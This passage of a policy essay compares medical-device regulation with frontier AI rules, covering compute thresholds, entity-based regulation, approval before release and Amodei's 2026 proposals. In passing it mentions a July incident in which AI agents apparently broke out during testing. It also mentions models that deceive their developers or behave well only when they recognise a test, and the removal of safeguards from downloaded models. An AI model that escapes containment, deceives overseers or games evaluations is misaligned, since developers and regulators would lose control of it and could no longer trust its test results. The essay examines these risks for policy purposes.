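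| Rule | What triggers it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, high-risk systems | A listed use, or a role in a regulated product that needs outside assessment | Manage risks, keep logs, allow human oversight |
| AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10^25 training operations, or designation by the Commission | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents |
| California SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations; most duties apply only to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical incidents, normally within 15 days |
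| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | Publish safety protocols; report incidents within 72 hours |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal | A developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on advanced general AI | Left open, from disclosure to constant inspection |

SB 53 covers activities that device law would not. Large developers must send the state regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, so the law can apply to models that are not on sale. But its definition of a critical incident is narrow. Losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A break-in that compromised only computers would not meet that test, though it might count under a separate clause about models that deceive their developers.

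The Californian law also resembles device law in that a developer can reduce its obligations by promising less, much as the maker of a wellness app can by claiming less. The developer writes its own safety framework, and the state holds it to that framework. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* similarly objects that no existing law requires a developer's safety practices to match the risks. It adds that each of the three leading developers has abandoned or worked around its own commitments in the past two years.

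#### Problems with counting compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training compute is a bad trigger for regulation because it is becoming a less reliable proxy for danger. They do not object to proxies in general, since the law uses them constantly.

Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024 that works through a problem before answering. The smaller version, o1-mini, beat many larger models at mathematics and coding, although it almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that the governor vetoed. Models of this kind also improve when they get more computing power for each answer, which a count of training operations leaves out. Caputo (2025) similarly concluded that rules that rely on training runs getting ever larger will become less effective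 as companies find other ways to improve their models.

Even how to count compute is open to dispute. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether the count should include the compute that one model uses to write training data for another, or the compute lost when a training run fails and has to restart. States could answer differently, and a company could arrange its work to stay just under the threshold.

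A law could refer directly to dangerous behaviour, such as a tendency to deceive. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that this would work yet, because experts disagree about how to measure such tendencies and because the law would give developers a reason not to look for them. Companies have a similar reason not to look when regulators rely on them to measure how many people use a general assistant for therapy.

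#### Regulating the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the law to any developer that spends enough on advanced AI, regardless of what its models can do or how customers use them. In their comparison, regulators can examine each drug because a pill does not usually become riskier after it leaves the factory, but they supervise banks themselves because a failure inside one can make a safe financial product dangerous overnight. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that an AI developer is more like a bank because attackers keep finding ways around a model's safeguards, and because the risks also depend on how well the company guards its secrets and vets its staff.

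Generative chatbots don't fit neatly into either product-by-product review or the supervision of firms used in banking. The FDA reviews each chatbot as a product, but a change of language model can alter it after the trial. Device law already partly addresses this by supervising the manufacturer's quality system, so it is closer to banking regulation than the contrast between them suggests.

A company-based rule also removes the need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly adjust and combine models, so a duty to report every new one would either cover trivial changes or miss important ones. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's approach, a developer could report at regular intervals on any major capabilities or dangerous tendencies it had found in any of its models.

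The approach has two obvious weaknesses. A developer might divide its spending among several companies to stay under the limit, though courts and banking regulators have long experience with that trick. The harder problem is that a law for billion-dollar companies will miss many of the systems with dangerous abilities if smaller developers can build them cheaply. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer to this.

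The second weakness already matters for mental health, because a small start-up such as Yara AI would never come near a threshold of $1 billion a year. Supervising OpenAI more closely would not show whether a small company's therapy app works. Ball and Ramakrishnan would accept some rules about particular uses, and their proposal does not cover narrow products.

They are much more critical of purpose-based rules for general AI. Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that required risk plans for AI decisions affecting matters such as employment, credit and healthcare. Because the bill defined a decision broadly, a small business might have had to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, where an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. This criticism of the bill is fair, but it applies less to device law, which places most duties on manufacturers and does not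 require every clinic to audit its software from scratch. Their stronger argument is that if training has given a model a tendency to deceive people, its users will rarely be able to detect this, so duties should not begin with the use.

### Approval before release

Several people have proposed that governments require companies to get approval before releasing frontier models, as the FDA does for drugs. Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested to the US Senate in 2023 that a new agency should license any AI effort above a certain level of capability.

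AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) explains that approval before sale is a strong form of control because a company cannot sell a drug until the FDA is satisfied, which gives it a strong incentive to produce good evidence. Once the drug is on sale, the agency's power drops sharply. The institute adds that FDA regulation has produced a great deal of knowledge about how drugs work, because companies had to find out in order to sell them. By comparison, little is known about most AI products.

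The institute thinks the FDA's methods suit finished applications best, because reviewers can test whether an application does what its maker says. The task may be impossible for foundation models, since nobody can list all the harms in advance. The institute suggests that financial regulation, which deals with risks that spread through a whole system, may be a better template. It also wants developers to document their models so that others can evaluate the products built on them.

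Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has studied the FDA's history, and Carson Ezell took up the same question in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a combination of required experiments and a government licence that depends on the results. They find four places where it fits frontier AI poorly:

- It is unclear what the product is, since developers keep changing models and connecting them to other software.
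- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to some of the harms.
- The risks can spread from one place to another, unlike most side effects of a drug.
- Many different companies and people take part in building and using a system.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility that approval could work, and they expect regulators to learn from milder rules and better testing methods. *Certified Safe* (2024) is more favourable and urges governments to consider an approval regime earnestly, but it also lists steps they should pursue before applying one to frontier models. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, whom the AI Now Institute quotes, reject the idea altogether, arguing that it would lead to "technological stagnation".

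The FDA considers a device's effectiveness as well as its safety, and it accepts more risk when the benefit is greater. To weigh risk against benefit, it has to know what the device is for. A reviewer can compare the relief a chatbot brings to depressed patients with the number of suicidal messages it misses. Reviewers cannot make an equivalent comparison for a general model, because its benefits range from medical research to quicker emails. An agency could block models whose dangers were unacceptable under any circumstances, but this would be more like inspecting a nuclear plant than approving a treatment.

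Licensing systems at release can also come too late. It would not have prevented the July break-in, which happened while OpenAI was testing its agents. To cover such cases, officials would need some authority over training and internal use.

### Amodei's proposals of November 2026

Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, asked for that kind of authority. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to slow down enough to proceed safely. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, describes the legislation he outlined:

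- Companies would assess the risks whenever they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would examine frontier models for national security risks, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block releases, training and internal use.
- Independent evaluators inside each company would have roughly the same access as employees.
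- A much more capable model would have to wait before it could help to build its successors.
- Legislation would moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

The wait would last 60 to 90 days, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version for itself. It also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve its security, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

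These proposals would cover the circumstances of the July break-in much better than approval at release. Evaluators inside the company could inspect the test environment before the agents ran, and officials could stop the work. But the proposals don't specify when a risk becomes unacceptable, and so much depends on that judgement that the law would need to give officials more guidance. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. This concern is practical, because ARI reported in August that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of frontier models based on unspecified criteria.

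David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would shape the rules to suit themselves. He argued that large developers can absorb the fixed costs, while the many small companies that customise models cannot. That argument would be weaker if the rules applied only above a spending or revenue threshold like those in the table, because small companies would be exempt. But the exemption would also cover their customised models, which worry safety advocates because people can download them and remove their safeguards.

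In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) objected in September to Amodei's earlier essay on the subject. He asked whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the commercial race its chief executive wanted to slow. Amodei partly answers this in his November essay, where he writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His commercial interest is still a reason to have other people draft the details.

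Some of the alternatives would give companies a larger role. Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation that all frontier developers would have to join, and says the executive branch is considering one. Its rules would have the force of law, and members could appeal to a supervising agency and then to a federal court. Critics expect such a body either to serve the industry or to stifle it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require developers to publish regular risk reports and hire an independent evaluator. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, Anthropic proposes rating evaluators and assigning them to companies so that companies can't pick the most lenient one. Device makers in Europe face a similar temptation, since they choose and pay their notified bodies.

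Congress has not passed any of this. VandeHei and Allen noted in early December that there were no new laws eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, but Stanton quotes a professor of public affairs who expects the administration to veto AI regulation. The states' role is also in dispute. Amodei wants federal law to be mainly a minimum that states can exceed, whereas the blueprint OpenAI published in June would override state laws, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

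### Purpose and nature are separate issues

Regulators of therapeutic chatbots rely on two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that rules should depend on a chatbot's purpose, so a chatbot for depression faces stricter control than one for relaxation. The second is that regulators can set these rules without deciding whether a chatbot understands or experiences anything.

Regulation by purpose does not work for much of general AI. The AI Act's drafters found that they could not classify a general model by its intended purpose, and the July break-in did not result from anybody's intended use. In both cases, regulators can still leave questions about a model's nature open. Officials apply the European threshold by counting the operations used to train a model, and the American laws by looking at compute, revenue and what a model has done. These capability-based and company-based rules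 do not depend on purpose, and they take no position on whether machines have minds.

SB 53 covers behaviour that sounds human without requiring officials to decide what a model intended. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes conduct by a model, without meaningful human oversight, that would amount to murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. Nevada's therapy law similarly depends on whether an AI service would count as professional care if a person provided it. The comparison in SB 53 is imperfect because theft normally requires a dishonest state of mind, so officials have to set that element aside or find a substitute in the model's behaviour.

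A law can regulate by purpose and still depend on the nature of the provider. The Illinois therapy ban applies to therapy and not to scheduling, but whether a provider may offer therapy depends on what the provider is.

The same-ruling test gives a clear result for containment. One official may think the agents in July had goals of their own, and another may think they only continued patterns from their training. Both should want the company to secure its test environment and report what happened. OpenAI's founders have gone further, arguing for shared limits on how far AI systems may surpass humans in intelligence. Developers would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold. Such a limit would be hard to measure, but it concerns what a system can do, not whether it is conscious.

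Regulating general AI systems by purpose still raises some questions about their inner workings. If a model behaves well in a thousand tests because it recognises that they are tests, the results are weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. Officials then need evidence about what is driving the behaviour, just as they need to know whether a chatbot will recognise an unusual suicidal message. They can look for that evidence by disguising tests as real work or by examining the model's internal computations. To do this, they need a view on whether a model can tell when it is being watched, but they don't have to decide whether it is conscious.

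### Which device tools still work

The parts of device law that do not depend on a product's purpose carry over best to general AI systems, and registration is the simplest of these. With a register of frontier developers, like the one for device makers, officials would at least know whom to call after an incident. Registering every agent would be harder, since one customer may start hundreds of copies for a few hours' work.

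Incident reporting can also be applied to general AI systems, and the AI Act and the state laws already use it. But reports about medical devices come largely from manufacturers, clinicians and patients, who know which product was involved. A company that is hacked may not know that an AI agent did it, or whose agent it was. Developers would therefore have to keep records that let investigators trace an attack to its source, and report near misses that no outsider could have seen.

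Change control plans are useful for general AI systems in a modified form. A frontier developer could commit to repeating its tests for dangerous abilities before each major update. These tests would only set limits on danger, since a general model would have no trial evidence, such as proof that it relieves depression, for them to protect. They would also need regular revision, because a more capable model may be able to cause harm in ways nobody had thought to test.

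Outside review before use is the regulatory tool that would affect companies most, and it has to begin earlier than it does for medical devices. An evaluator who arrives shortly before release can examine the finished model but has missed the months when the company was already using it internally. Recalls work well when a model runs on the developer's own computers, because the company can switch it off, but they hardly work once people have downloaded copies.

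Comparing a new product with a predicate, a similar device already legally on the market, does not work for frontier models, because developers release a new model to do things that the old one could not. Randomised trials with a single outcome are also unsuitable, unless somebody offers the model for a particular use.

A therapeutic chatbot built on a frontier model needs both kinds of regulation. The model's developer can best find out whether the model can help with an attack or escape from a test, while the chatbot's maker can best show that depressed patients recover. The FDA's proposed master file would connect the two, but filing would be voluntary, and American law doesn't require developers to tell chatbot makers how their models behave with people in crisis.
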